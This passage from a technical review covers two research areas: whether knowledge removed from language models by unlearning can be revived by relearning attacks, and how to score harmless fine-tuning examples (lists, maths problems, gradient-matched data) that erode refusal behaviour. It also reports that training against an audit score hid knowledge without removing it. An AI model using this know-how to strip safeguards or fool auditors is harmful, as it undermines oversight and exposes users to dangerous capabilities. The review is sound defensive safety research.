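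The main experiments produced no permanent forgetting that spared the other knowledge, and a tenth of the forgotten data was enough to restore performance. A method that updates only the most influential weights came closer. In one run, accuracy on the forgotten material fell to 37.8% and relearning raised it only to 46.9%, while accuracy on the retained material fell from 65.5% to 55.9%. The internal shift was 11.8, almost the same as for the gradient-ascent model that recovered completely. But the gradient-ascent model relearned from the forgotten data, and this one from half of the retained data. The size of a shift therefore has to be interpreted for a particular relearning attack, and the forgetting may look permanent here only because the attack was weak.

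### How J-Access works

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, look for the forgotten facts instead of measuring how far activations have moved. Their score, J-Access, estimates how close a fact still is to the model's output. They tested it on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. TOFU comes with an original model trained on all the authors and a retain-only model trained without the 10% of authors to be forgotten.

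They first ask the unlearned model a question that is about a forgotten author but doesn't contain the answer. They record the activation $h_{\ell,p}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $p$ in the text, for a range of layers from the middle of the model onwards.

A middle layer's activation is not yet in the form that the output layer uses, so Song and colleagues translate it with a *Jacobian*. This is a matrix of rates of change, which describes how each number in a later layer's activation responds to a small change in each number of the earlier one. They average it over ordinary text:

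$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{T,p'}}{\partial h_{\ell,p}}\right], \qquad p' \ge p.$$

Here $T$ is the later layer, and $p'$ is the same position or a later one, since a language model's activations influence only what comes after them. Multiplying the activation by $J_\ell$ approximates what the intervening layers would do to it. The model's own output matrix $W_U$ then turns the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

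$$z_{\ell,p} = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_\ell h_{\ell,p}).$$

The author's name counts as accessible if any part of it ranks among the ten highest-scoring tokens at any of the layers and positions examined. Song and colleagues count only questions on which the model doesn't state the name, because ordinary output tests would catch the others. Let $A(\theta)$ be the share of these questions for which the name is accessible.

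This share is not zero even for a model that never learned about the author, since a name can reach the top ten by chance. They therefore compare the unlearned model $\theta_u$ with the original model $\theta_0$ and the retain-only model $\theta_g$ on the same questions:

$$\text{J-Access} = \frac{A(\theta_u)-A(\theta_g)}{A(\theta_0)-A(\theta_g)}.$$

A score of 1 means the names are as accessible in the unlearned model as in the original, and a score of 0 means they are as accessible as in the retain-only model. For example, if the names were accessible on 80% of questions in the original model, 20% in the retain-only model and 50% in the unlearned model, the score would be 0.5.

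Song and colleagues applied this to 398 public checkpoints from eight unlearning methods. In 85% of them, forgotten names were more accessible than in the retain-only model. The median score was 0.69, so the typical model had moved less than a third of the way from the original to the retain-only model. Median scores by method ranged from 0.00 for NPO to 1.00 for a method that trains the model to answer "I don't know". Checkpoints from the same method also varied widely, so the choice of method is a poor predictor of how much knowledge remains.

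### Does the score predict recovery?

Song and colleagues attacked a selection of these models. Like Deeb and Roger, they retrained each model on some forgotten authors and tested it on others. A fact counted as revived if the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one was less than half the original model's overlap before the attack and at least half afterwards. They gave the retain-only model the same training and subtracted its revival rate, which leaves the *excess revival* that fresh learning doesn't explain. They measured recovery time as the first step at which the average probability of the correct answers reached half its original level.

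These are rank correlations, which run from −1 for opposite orderings to +1 for identical ones:

| J-Access before the attack, compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Excess revival, all attacked models | +0.35 |
| Excess revival, adjusted for forgetting and general ability in outputs | +0.33 |
| Excess revival, within each unlearning method | +0.45 |
| The same, counting words from the answers as well as names | +0.71 |
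| Excess revival, only models that passed an output test of forgetting | +0.18 |
| Steps to recover, all attacked models | −0.70 |

The correlation with steps to recover is strong, but the model's outputs alone might explain it. A model that already gives the correct answers a fairly high probability before the attack needs less change to reach the threshold. Song and colleagues adjusted the revival correlation for output scores, and it hardly changed, but they did not adjust their published correlation for steps.

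The weakest result, +0.18, was for models that passed an output test. Among these, J-Access did little to identify which would regain the removed knowledge. An internal measure would be most useful for these models, because when a model fails the test, the developer already knows that unlearning hasn't worked.

The score could not predict which individual facts would return either. Given one fact that returned and one that didn't, the preregistered version of the score ranked the returned fact higher 50.4% of the time, where chance is 50%. Ranking facts by the probability the model assigned to the correct answer before the attack did slightly better, at 58.2%.

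Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning leaves facts in place but blocks a route that many of them share. Training on a few authors would then reopen the route for every author, and details of the attack would determine which facts returned. This fits both results, since the state of a shared route would affect how much a model recovers overall but not which facts it recovers. It also fits Deeb and Roger's finding that retraining on some facts brings back others. But Song and colleagues did not identify such a route in these models.

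### Moving activations between models

The *Unlearning Depth Score* tests whether another model can still use the knowledge in the unlearned model's activations. In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) compute it by *activation patching*, which means copying activations from one model into another.

They run the original model on a question with its correct answer and record the log-probability of each answer token. Next they run the retain-only model on the same text, copy its activations at one layer into the original model, and let the original's remaining layers finish the computation. The average log-probability of the answer drops by $\Delta^{\text{ret}}_\ell$. A large drop means that layer $\ell$ of the original carries knowledge that the retain-only model lacks. They then repeat the procedure with activations from the unlearned model,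 which gives a drop of $\Delta^{\text{unl}}_\ell$. The share of the knowledge that unlearning has erased at that layer is

$$r_\ell = \frac{\Delta^{\text{unl}}_\ell}{\Delta^{\text{ret}}_\ell},$$

limited to values between 0 and 1. The score for the question averages $r_\ell$ over the layers where $\Delta^{\text{ret}}_\ell$ exceeds 0.05, giving more weight to layers that carry more of the knowledge:

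$$\mathrm{UDS} = \frac{\sum_\ell \Delta^{\text{ret}}_\ell\, r_\ell}{\sum_\ell \Delta^{\text{ret}}_\ell}.$$

A score of 0 means the original model can still use everything in the activations, and a score of 1 means the activations are no more useful than those of the retain-only model. A high score therefore indicates deletion, unlike a high J-Access score, which indicates that knowledge remains.

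Patching can find knowledge that a direct reading misses. In one example, a model trained to answer "I don't know" had apparently forgotten that an author wrote historical fiction. Decoding its middle layers directly into words, without a Jacobian, gave an erasure score of 0.80, which suggested that most of the knowledge was gone. But at layer 13, patching in the retain-only model's activations lowered the answer's log-probability by 1.299, while patching in the unlearned model's lowered it by only 0.299. Unlearning had therefore erased only 23% of the knowledge at that layer, and the overall depth score was 0.21. Lee and colleagues explain that unlearning can rotate activations into a form that the output matrix can't decode but later layers can still correct.

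The score was tested on separating 30 models trained on the forgotten authors from 30 trained without them. Given one model of each kind, it ordered the two correctly 97.1% of the time, the best result among 20 measures. Two diagnostics that also appear in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* did much worse. Centred kernel alignment, which compares the overall geometry of activations, was correct 64.8% of the time, and a measure based on Fisher information was correct 71.2% of the time.

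Lee and colleagues also found that the depth score stayed fairly stable when they compressed 150 unlearned models or retrained them briefly on the forgotten data. They conclude that the score strongly predicts lasting erasure and could let developers skip many tests after an attack. That conclusion doesn't follow from stability, because by their own account, one pass of training restores a model's answers while barely changing the knowledge that the score measures.

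Song and colleagues provide more direct evidence. Across their unlearned models, the depth score and J-Access had a rank correlation of −0.72, so the two measures gave largely consistent results even though they work differently. In an experiment on whether developers can use J-Access as a training target, they also compared the depth score with what happened after an attack.

### Training against the score

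If accessible knowledge returns faster, a developer might hope to slow relearning by adding J-Access to the unlearning loss. Song and colleagues tried this with a penalty of increasing strength, using three random seeds for each setting. For comparison, they chose versions of two ordinary methods, GradDiff and RMU, with very high and very low depth scores:

| Unlearned model | J-Access | Depth score | Revival after attack |
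|---|---|---|---|
| No J-Access penalty | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.283 |
| Penalty strength 5 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.347 |
| Penalty strength 10 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.387 |
| GradDiff, high depth score | 0.09 | 0.97 | 0.025 |
| GradDiff, low depth score | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.800 |
| RMU, high depth score | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.000 |
| RMU, low depth score | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.695 |

The penalty lowered J-Access from 0.67 to 0.55, but revival rose from 0.283 to 0.387. Song and colleagues conclude that training made the model's knowledge harder for J-Access to detect by changing the activations it reads, without removing what the attack could use. The penalty may also have interfered with the rest of unlearning, since general ability fell from 0.53 to 0.47. In either case, a developer who trained against the score and then used it as evidence of safety would have chosen the most vulnerable of the three models.

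The depth score did not reflect the change either, staying between 0.75 and 0.78 while revival rose by about a third. It was much better at separating the ordinary methods. By J-Access, the GradDiff model with the low depth score looked slightly safer than the model without a penalty (0.62 against 0.67), although the GradDiff model's facts revived nearly three times as often. Their depth scores (0.34 and 0.75) ranked them correctly. But these are a few hand-picked models, and nobody has yet trained a model against the depth score to see whether the score fails in the same way.

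### Information shared with the original model

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, compare the unlearned model with the original in bits of information. Let $Y$ record whether a piece of text belongs to the forgotten data, and let $B$ and $U$ be the activations that the original and unlearned models produce for that text. The information about $Y$ in the original model's activations has two parts:

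$$I(Y;B) = I^{B}_{\text{unique}} + I_{\text{shared}}.$$

Unlearning has removed the unique part, which is present only in the original model. The shared part remains in the unlearned model, and Goel and colleagues call it *residual knowledge*. To estimate it, they train two simple classifiers to recognise forgotten text, one from each model's activations, and force them to make the same predictions. The more accurate the classifiers are under that constraint, the more information the two models share.

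On TOFU, with a Llama model, gradient ascent left 0.41 bits of residual knowledge, NPO left 0.26 and RMU left 0.08. A model retrained without the forgotten data had 0.002 bits. SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, scored about the same as RMU on the standard output test of forgetting (0.73 against 0.72) but left 0.14 bits, nearly twice as much as RMU.

Goel and colleagues then attacked the unlearned models, either by fine-tuning them on a small set of harmless examples or by deleting an internal direction without any training. The correlation between residual knowledge and attack success was 0.60 for Llama models, 0.65 for Gemma and 0.71 for Qwen with fine-tuning, and 0.45, 0.56 and 0.51 with deletion. A baseline that uses a model's outputs to infer whether it trained on a text had lower correlations in all six comparisons, between 0.24 and 0.51. However, the analysis pools different model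 sizes, datasets and unlearning methods, so part of the relationship may come from methods that unlearn weakly by any measure. The published correlations also do not measure recovery time.

Another difficulty is that $Y$ records whether a text belongs to the forgotten data, not what the text says. A model may recognise a forgotten author's name without knowing anything about the author's books, so residual knowledge isn't quite the knowledge an attacker wants. The estimate is also a lower bound, so a high value is a clear warning, but a low one may mean only that simple classifiers couldn't find the information. Deeb and Roger point out that such classifiers do poorly on RMU models that jailbreaks can still get answers from.

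The measures also rank methods differently. RMU left the least residual knowledge in all three model families that Goel and colleagues tested, but its median J-Access score, 0.88, was among the highest of the eight methods. Different settings may explain some of this, since Song and colleagues found depth scores of 0.17 and 0.99 in different RMU models. A developer therefore can't rely on a method's average score to judge a particular model.

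### Which changes are easy to reverse?

These correlations don't establish that the traces cause fast recovery. *Lost but not erased* (2026) tests this more directly, though in speech models. A model that had learned German and then lost it relearned the language faster than comparison models. The experimenters swapped groups of layers between this model and a comparison model. Its advantage shrank most when they swapped the earliest layers, which process sounds before the model recognises speech units. So in this case the trace that sped up relearning lay mainly in those layers.

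For language models, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation based on directions in the activations. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on text to be forgotten and used PCA to order the directions by how much the activations varied along them. A few *dominant components* account for most of the variation, and many *minor components* account for the rest. For a component $v_k$, they measure how much of the change from unlearning an attack reverses:

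$$R_k = \frac{(h_u - h_r)\cdot v_k}{(h_u - h_o)\cdot v_k}.$$

Here $h_o$, $h_u$ and $h_r$ are the activations in the original, unlearned and relearned models. A value of 1 means full reversal. Unlearning mainly changed the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of those changes. Relearning reversed much less of the change in minor components.

Their theoretical account simplifies training by assuming that outputs respond linearly to small weight changes. It also assumes that the attacker's data vary along the same dominant directions as the forgotten text. After $t$ attack steps,

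$$R_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2 t},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along the component and $c$ is a constant. To illustrate, suppose $c\sigma_k^2$ is 0.1 for a dominant component. An attack then reverses 90% of the change in 23 steps. For a minor component with a hundredth of the variance, the same attack reverses about 2%, and reaching 90% takes about 2,300 steps.

The formula can't hold for badly damaged models, because it predicts that relearning reverses the same fraction of the change however large the change was. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* measured shifts along the two most dominant directions and found that relearning reduced the shift from 11.5 to 1.4 at the middle learning rate, but only from 133 to 105 at the highest.

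Xiao and colleagues tested the idea by changing how unlearning works. Their method, MCU, removes the dominant components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, which pushes the changes into minor ones. They evaluated it with Deeb and Roger's split between training and test facts. These are the scores on held-out questions about hacking, on which the original model scored 57.6%:

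| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After attack | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 26.0 |
| RMU with MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% | 25.1 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 17.0 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 5.7 |

MLP Breaking disrupts the outputs of the model's feedforward layers, and CIR removes dominant components from the gradient at each unlearning step. MCU barely helped RMU on its own but helped more when combined with CIR. The attack then raised the score by 5.7 points instead of 17.0, but this overstates the benefit, because about half of the difference comes from a higher score before the attack. After the attack, the two models' scores were 5.6 points apart. Removing the same number of random or middle-ranking components instead left scores of about 37%, which supports the claim that the dominant components matter.

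This is evidence for a cause of fast recovery, but Xiao and colleagues did not use it to predict recovery speed. An auditor could calculate before an attack how much of the change lies in dominant components, but nobody has tested how well that figure ranks a large set of unlearned models by recovery speed.

In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) forecast relearning from changes in the weights. In a layer that multiplies its inputs by a matrix, the gradient for each weight is proportional to the input it receives. If an input is active on forgotten text but not on retained text, an attacker who trains only on retained text can hardly change the weights connected to it. Their score, FRAG, is therefore high when unlearning has changed weights that matter more for forgotten text than for retained text. The argument weakens when the attacker can train on forgotten text,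 because that text activates those inputs.

When the attack used both kinds of data, the rank correlation between FRAG and the amount of recovery was −0.78 across 30 models, compared with −0.36 for the plain distance between the original and unlearned weights. FRAG mostly separates methods that delete selected weights from methods that change nearly all of them slightly. Among the methods of the second kind, RMU had the highest average FRAG score on both Llama models, which should predict the least recovery, but models unlearned with RMU recovered the most knowledge.

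### What an outside auditor would lack

An auditor who downloads an open-weight model may have nothing else to compare it with. Each of these measures needs more than that:

| Measure | Original weights | Retain-only model | Forgotten material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean PCA distance | Yes | No | Sample texts |
| J-Access | Yes | Yes | Questions and names |
| Unlearning Depth Score | Yes | For the 0–1 scale | Questions and answers |
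| Residual knowledge | Yes | No | Labelled forgotten and other texts |
| Share of change in dominant components | Yes | No | Sample texts |
| FRAG | Yes | No | Samples of forgotten and retained text |

The retain-only model is the hardest to obtain. TOFU can supply one because the model learns about the invented authors in a short fine-tuning run. For knowledge learned in pretraining, a developer would have to repeat the pretraining without it, which unlearning is meant to avoid, so the developer will usually lack this model too.

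Lee and colleagues propose a method that doesn't need a retain-only model. They patch the unlearned model's activations into the original model and average the drop in log-probability. This average ranked 150 models almost exactly as the full score did, with a correlation of 0.994. Because it has no fixed scale, it can show which models had more knowledge removed, but not whether enough was removed from any of them.

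An outside auditor is also likely to lack the original weights, which every measure in the table uses. If a company applied unlearning to a public model, anyone can download the original. But a developer who removes dangerous knowledge before release has good reason to keep the earlier version private, since publishing it would make that knowledge available. Then only the developer, or an auditor with the developer's permission, can compute the measures.

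A substitute for the forgotten material is easier to find. An auditor can write questions about the topic or use a public set such as WMDP, but without the developer's list, these questions may miss part of what unlearning targeted. With only the questions and the released weights, the auditor can retrain the model on some facts and test it on others, as Deeb and Roger did. This test requires less access than any of the internal measures, but it is itself an attack and may restore the dangerous knowledge.

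## Which harmless examples will erode a given model's safety?

A company that plans to fine-tune a downloaded model on harmless data can't find the risky examples by reading them. As *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out, such examples get past toxicity filters entirely. An example's risk depends on how it would change the weights, which varies with the model as well as the example.

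How much training on Alpaca erodes safety depends on the model. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 random Alpaca examples and measured an attack success rate of 13.0%. Guo and colleagues measured 76.2% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the same number of examples, passes, batch size and learning rate. The two studies used different harmful requests and different judges, which may explain part of the gap. But He and colleagues also found rates of 26% to 34% for three other models in their own test.

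### Representation and gradient matching

He and colleagues look for harmless examples that produce activations or gradients in the model similar to those of harmful examples. Both methods rely on *cosine similarity*, which SEAM also applies to gradients and which is the dot product of two lists of numbers divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the directions are the same, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. For $(3,4)$ and $(4,3)$, the dot product is 24 and each length is 5, so the similarity is $24/25 = 0.96$. Doubling $(3,4)$ to $(6,8)$ leaves the similarity at 0.96, because cosine similarity ignores length.

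*Representation matching* compares activations. Let $h(z)$ be the final-layer activation at the last token of the answer in example $z$. For each harmful example $z$, the method selects the $K$ harmless examples $z'$ with the highest similarity:

$$\text{Top-}K_{\,z'\in\mathcal{D}_{\text{benign}}}\ \cos\big(h(z), h(z')\big).$$

He and colleagues assume that examples with similar activations will also change the model in similar ways.

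*Gradient matching* measures the change more directly, using the same dot product of gradients as hibernated backdoors. The larger this product is, the more a small training step on a harmless example lowers the loss on a harmful one. An attacker who plants a hibernated backdoor makes it large on purpose, but it can also be large by accident. Both gradients depend on the weights $\theta$, so the same pair of examples can score high on one model and low on another.

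He and colleagues compute each gradient from the first ten tokens of the answer, where a model usually shows whether it is going to refuse. They scale the gradients to equal length, since raw gradients favoured short answers. They then average the gradients over ten harmful requests with compliant answers to get $g_{\text{harm}}$, and over the same requests with safe answers to get $g_{\text{safe}}$. The method selects the harmless examples with the highest score

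$$s(z;\theta) = g(z)\cdot g_{\text{harm}} - g(z)\cdot g_{\text{safe}}.$$

The second term corrects for what the harmful and safe examples have in common. Suppose $g_{\text{harm}}$ is $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $g_{\text{safe}}$ is $(0.8, 0.6)$. A harmless example with gradient $(0.8, 0.6)$ has a similarity of 0.96 to the harmful direction and 1 to the safe one, so it scores −0.04. An example with gradient $(0, 1)$ has similarities of 0.8 and 0.6, so it scores 0.2. With the first term alone, the example with gradient $(0.8, 0.6)$ would score higher.

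### Results with 100 examples

He and colleagues used each method to select 100 examples from Alpaca and 100 from Dolly, after removing anything with obviously harmful content. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on each selection and tested it on 520 harmful requests. GPT-3.5 judged the replies, and only those with the highest harmfulness rating counted as successful attacks. These are averages over five runs:

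| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 by representation matching | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| 100 by gradient matching | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| Whole dataset | 34.6% | 44.8% |

The original model complied with none of the requests. Training on 100 openly harmful examples raised its compliance rate to 65.8%, and training on the harmless examples selected from Alpaca raised it about as much.

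The ranking worked only when it included the safe direction. When He and colleagues ranked Alpaca by similarity to the harmful gradient alone, the 100 highest-scoring examples produced a rate of 46.6% and the 100 lowest-scoring ones 53.1%. When they used both terms, the rates were 66.5% and 3.8%.

Representation matching was less dependable. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its ranking was backwards, with the top 100 examples producing a rate of 18.3% and the bottom 100 producing 47.3%. With gradient matching, the top 100 produced 53.4% and the bottom 100 produced 19.4%, although this last figure varied widely between runs. *DataShield* (2026), a newer method that also avoids computing gradients, measures how far an example shifts activations along a direction associated with compliance. In most comparisons on Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, the 1,000 examples it rated most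 dangerous did more damage than those other methods selected.

Gradient matching is sensitive to the harmful reference examples it starts from. In one comparison, using five reference examples instead of ten reduced the attack success rate for the top 100 selected examples from 54.8% to 17.1%. A low score may therefore mean only that the reference set was poor.

### Lists and mathematics

Many of the selected examples were lists or mathematics problems. Representation matching picked mostly lists from Alpaca. When the harmful reference examples were about illegal activities, 45 of the 100 examples that gradient matching picked were requests for a list. When the reference examples were hate speech, 32 were mathematics problems or unit conversions.

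To test whether the format itself was the cause, He and colleagues trained the model on 100 randomly chosen list examples, which produced a rate of 39.4%, and on 100 mathematics examples, which produced 56.3%. They also rewrote the answers in random Alpaca examples as lists, and the rate rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. This is strong evidence that format matters, because the questions stayed the same.

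One possible reason is that refusals depend heavily on the first few words of a reply. A model that has learned to begin with "1." may skip the apology that would have begun a refusal. The gradients only partly support this kind of explanation. On average, gradients from lists and GSM8K were more similar to harmful gradients (0.05 and 0.01) than those from random examples were (about −0.04). But random GSM8K problems did about as much damage as random lists (41.0% against 39.4%), despite their lower similarity.

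### Similarity within a dataset

Hsiung and colleagues found damaging examples without comparing them to harmful ones. They used Llama-2-7B-Chat's activations to sort Alpaca into 20 clusters, then drew 100 random examples from a cluster of list questions. By their measure, training on these was 15.7% more damaging than training on the 100 selected by representation matching. On Dolly, the difference was 16.3%.

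This is surprising, because the random lists that He and colleagues tested did much less damage than their matched examples. But they found their lists by searching for phrases such as "Give a list of", whereas a cluster contains examples that the model represents similarly. Hsiung and colleagues think the model overfits to such uniform data.

The way gradients add up could also contribute. The sum of 100 gradients of length 1 has length 100 if they all point the same way, but only 10 if they are all perpendicular to one another. So 100 similar examples can move the model much further than 100 varied ones, even if every example has the same score. Methods that score examples one at a time miss this effect.

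Hsiung and colleagues also argue that safety training fails sooner when its data resemble the data used for later fine-tuning. Their figure of "up to 10.33%" appears to come from Llama-2-13B models given 5,000 safety examples each. After training on dialogue summaries, the model whose safety examples most resembled the summaries gave unsafe replies 80.3% of the time, compared with 70.0% for the model whose examples least resembled them. But models of these two kinds had averaged 16.7% and 10.3% before that training, so more than half of the gap may already have existed. The pattern reversed slightly when the 7-billion-weight versions were trained on 100 openly harmful examples, with 69.7% unsafe replies from the low-similarity model and 67.0% from the high-similarity one. Similarity to the safety data is therefore a weak predictor, especially since the differences in their other results were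 small.

### The size of the gradient

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (April 2026) uses a simpler score, the length of an example's gradient, and needs no harmful or safe examples. The experimenters trained two models on 3,000 Dolly examples chosen in different ways and measured these attack success rates:

| Training examples | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
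| None | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Gradients closest to the median | 5.8% | 4.9% |

A gradient is large when the desired answer differs greatly from what the model would have written. In Dolly, large gradients often came from short answers to questions that the model would have answered at length. The score may therefore partly measure answer length, which is why He and colleagues scaled their gradients. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) looks for examples that are unusual within a harmless dataset. It found a similar length bias in its first scoring method and corrected for it.

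The experimenters then used the score as a filter, keeping only the 20% of each batch with gradients closest to the median. They trained three models on four tasks in turn and averaged the attack success rate over the four stages. The average for Qwen2.5 was 10.2% with the filter, 31.1% with random selection and 36.7% with all the data. In the same order, the averages were 18.3%, 31.9% and 44.2% for Llama 3.1, and 6.0%, 11.8% and 16.6% for Qwen3-4B. Random selection is the fairer comparison because training on less data may itself do less damage.

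Average task performance was 2 to 3 points higher with the filter than with random selection on the two Qwen models, and about the same on Llama. Keeping the examples with the smallest gradients instead made all three models even safer, but lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points. The method increased computing time by 51%.

The proposed explanation is that large gradients pull the model back towards its pretrained state, in line with the elasticity theory. The evidence for this is thin. In one group of Qwen2.5's final-layer weights, the similarity between an example's gradient and the direction back to the pretrained weights averaged 0.119 for large gradients and 0.104 for moderate ones. There was no difference in the middle layers. The filter could work well even if this explanation is wrong.

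### Filtering and its false positives

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, designed a filter for companies that fine-tune models on their customers' data. The score starts from a harmful test request $x_s$ and compares how strongly the model favours two possible first words, "I" (as in "I cannot") and "Sure":

$$S(\theta) = \text{logit}_{\text{I}}(x_s) - \text{logit}_{\text{Sure}}(x_s).$$

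A *logit* is the raw score that a model gives a token before turning scores into probabilities. For a training example $z$, the harmfulness score is

$$g\big(\nabla L(\theta_0, z)\big)\cdot\nabla S(\theta_0),$$

where $\theta_0$ is the model before fine-tuning and $g$ is the optimiser's rule for turning a gradient into an update. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction to $g$, so a positive score means that the example makes refusal less likely. For small learning rates, the score approximates how much safer the final model would be if the example were left out. One test request is usually enough. Scores from a single request had a correlation of 0.92 with the average over nine others.

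In the main tests, Hu and colleagues mixed 1,000 harmless examples of dialogue summaries with 100 that were meant to damage safety. After fine-tuning on the mixture, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had these attack success rates:

| Added examples | No filter | Llama Guard | GradShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions with answers | 98% | 7% | 1% |
| Toxic conversations | 16% | 11% | 6% |
| Identity shift | 75% | 53% | 1% |

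Llama Guard classifies text by its content. The identity-shift examples, which give the model being trained an obedient new persona, contain nothing for Llama Guard to detect, and GradShield's advantage was largest on these examples. Filtering became harder as the proportion of harmful data grew. When half the data was harmful, one round of filtering left a rate of 26%, and a second round cut it to 1%. When 90% was harmful, the rate was still 25% after two rounds.

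Hu and colleagues report how well models did their tasks after training on the filtered data, but not how many harmless examples the filter removed. Summaries were as good as without filtering, while accuracy on two sets of science questions fell from 97% to 94% and from 81% to 79%. Each set had 100 test questions, so the drops were only two or three questions. But a model can lose many redundant training examples without getting worse at its task, so the filter could still have removed a large share of the harmless examples.

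The design also limits the harm from false positives by filtering only when needed. The company first fine-tunes on the full dataset and then tests the model's safety. If the model passes, no examples are removed. If it fails and the scores form a single bell curve, the filter removes every example that scores more than two standard deviations above the average. In a normal distribution, that is about 23 in every 1,000 examples, whether or not they caused the damage.

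These experiments show that the score can find planted examples, but they give less evidence that it can find harmless data that erodes safety by itself. GradShield generally gave Alpaca lower scores than the harmful datasets, even though fine-tuning on Alpaca alone can make some models comply with most harmful requests.

The largest test on ordinary data is by Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*. They scored all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, by how closely each gradient matched those of unsafe answers. To save computation, they used only the last four layers of a model with 0.6 billion weights, and the scoring took about an hour on eight graphics processors. They removed the highest-scoring 20%, trained three small models on the rest and attacked them with prompts optimised to defeat refusals:

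| Model | All the data | Filtered by a language model | Filtered by gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

The filter also did better than the two-sided score of He and colleagues, and the models kept most of their ability in mathematics, programming and medicine. The filter tended to remove simple programming tasks, arithmetic word problems, and mathematics examples that contained error messages from failed Python code. Reddy and colleagues stress that these patterns don't establish a cause.

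False positives are hard even to define in ordinary data. Nobody has labelled which of the roughly 188,000 removed examples were dangerous, and finding out would require retraining the model without particular examples and checking whether it became safer. The filter was set in advance to remove 20% of the examples, so it would have removed the same share of a dataset that did no damage.

### Is avoiding the worst examples enough?

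Guo and colleagues conclude that outlying examples are sufficient to break safety but not necessary. They tested whether leaving such examples out would prevent the loss of safety in their three versions of Llama 3.1, trained with no, 256 and about 10,000 extra safety examples. They fine-tuned each version on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients were least like those of harmful examples. The attack success rates were 52.7%, 54.2% and 54.6%, compared with 76.2%, 83.0% and 63.4% for random examples. When they chose the 100 examples with the method from *Benign Samples Matter!*, the rates were 66.7%, 61.8% and 70.6%.

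The first of these tests is weaker than it looks because, as Guo and colleagues describe it, they ranked examples only by similarity to harmful gradients. That one-sided ranking had already failed on Llama 2, where the 100 lowest-ranked examples produced a rate of 53.1%, almost the same as in the new test. Adding the safe direction to the ranking reduced the rate to 3.8%. Repeating the experiment on Llama 3.1 with the two-sided score would show whether the examples it ranks lowest are safe for that model too.

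Other results still support a milder version of the conclusion, that filtering can reduce the damage but some of it seems to come from fine-tuning in general. With the two-sided score, the lowest-ranked examples from Dolly and GSM8K still raised Llama 2's rate from zero to between 17% and 20%. For the models trained on filtered Tulu 3 data, 30% to 41% of attacks still succeeded. The remaining damage seems to include drift that builds up over many steps, which a score computed at the starting weights doesn't capture.

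### From ranking examples to ranking models

He and colleagues took the examples they had selected from Alpaca using Llama-2-7B-Chat and trained three other models on them. The last three columns give attack success rates:

| Model trained | Random | Representation matching | Gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 13.0% | 71.0% | 66.5% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 28.8% | 71.8% | 61.8% |
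| Llama-3-8B-Chat | 25.9% | 57.0% | 43.3% |
| Gemma-7B-Instruct | 34.2% | 49.3% | 48.8% |

The selected examples weakened safety in every model, but their lead over random examples shrank from more than 50 points on the original model to about 15 on Gemma, which was also trained at a lower learning rate. The scores therefore reflect both general properties of the data, such as list formatting, and something specific to the model. Reddy and colleagues' filter transferred well enough that a small Qwen model could be used to choose data for Llama and Olmo.

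Scores that transfer well between models are convenient for filtering but less useful for comparing the models. If an example got the same score on every model, the score would reflect only the example. To find hidden differences in susceptibility, an auditor needs the differences in an example's score between models.

There is some evidence that the answer depends partly on the model. Hu and colleagues scored the same data with successive versions of a model during fine-tuning. The scores stopped separating harmful from harmless examples once the model had been trained on harmful data. That model already behaved differently, though, so testing its outputs would have revealed the change. Reddy and colleagues scored 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 of secure code on two models that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure code. An insecure example scored higher than a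 secure one 86.5% of the time on a Mistral model but only 60.4% on a Qwen model. They computed the scores by comparing the code with each model's own harmful replies, so the difference may come from the replies as well as the weights.

None of these studies uses the scores to rank models by susceptibility. Reddy and colleagues say their method doesn't need scores whose sizes are comparable across models. Hsiung and colleagues come closest. They suggest that a fine-tuning service keep several safety-trained models and pick the one whose safety data least resemble the customer's data. Choosing this way requires access to the safety data, which most developers keep private. And because the method compares datasets, it would rate any two models trained on the same safety data equally, even if one was much easier to retrain.

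Scores computed from the models themselves can have the same limitation. Rescaling the query and key matrices leaves the final-layer activations unchanged, so representation matching can't distinguish two copies that learn at different speeds. Gradient matching can also fail to distinguish them when it scales gradients to equal length. In the two-weight model from earlier, with output $abx$, every gradient is a multiple of $(b, a)$. The cosine similarity between any two examples with nonzero gradients is therefore 1 or −1 at both $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$. The unscaled dot product is proportional to $a^2 + b^2$, which is 50 times as large at the second setting, so the model learns faster there at a small learning rate.

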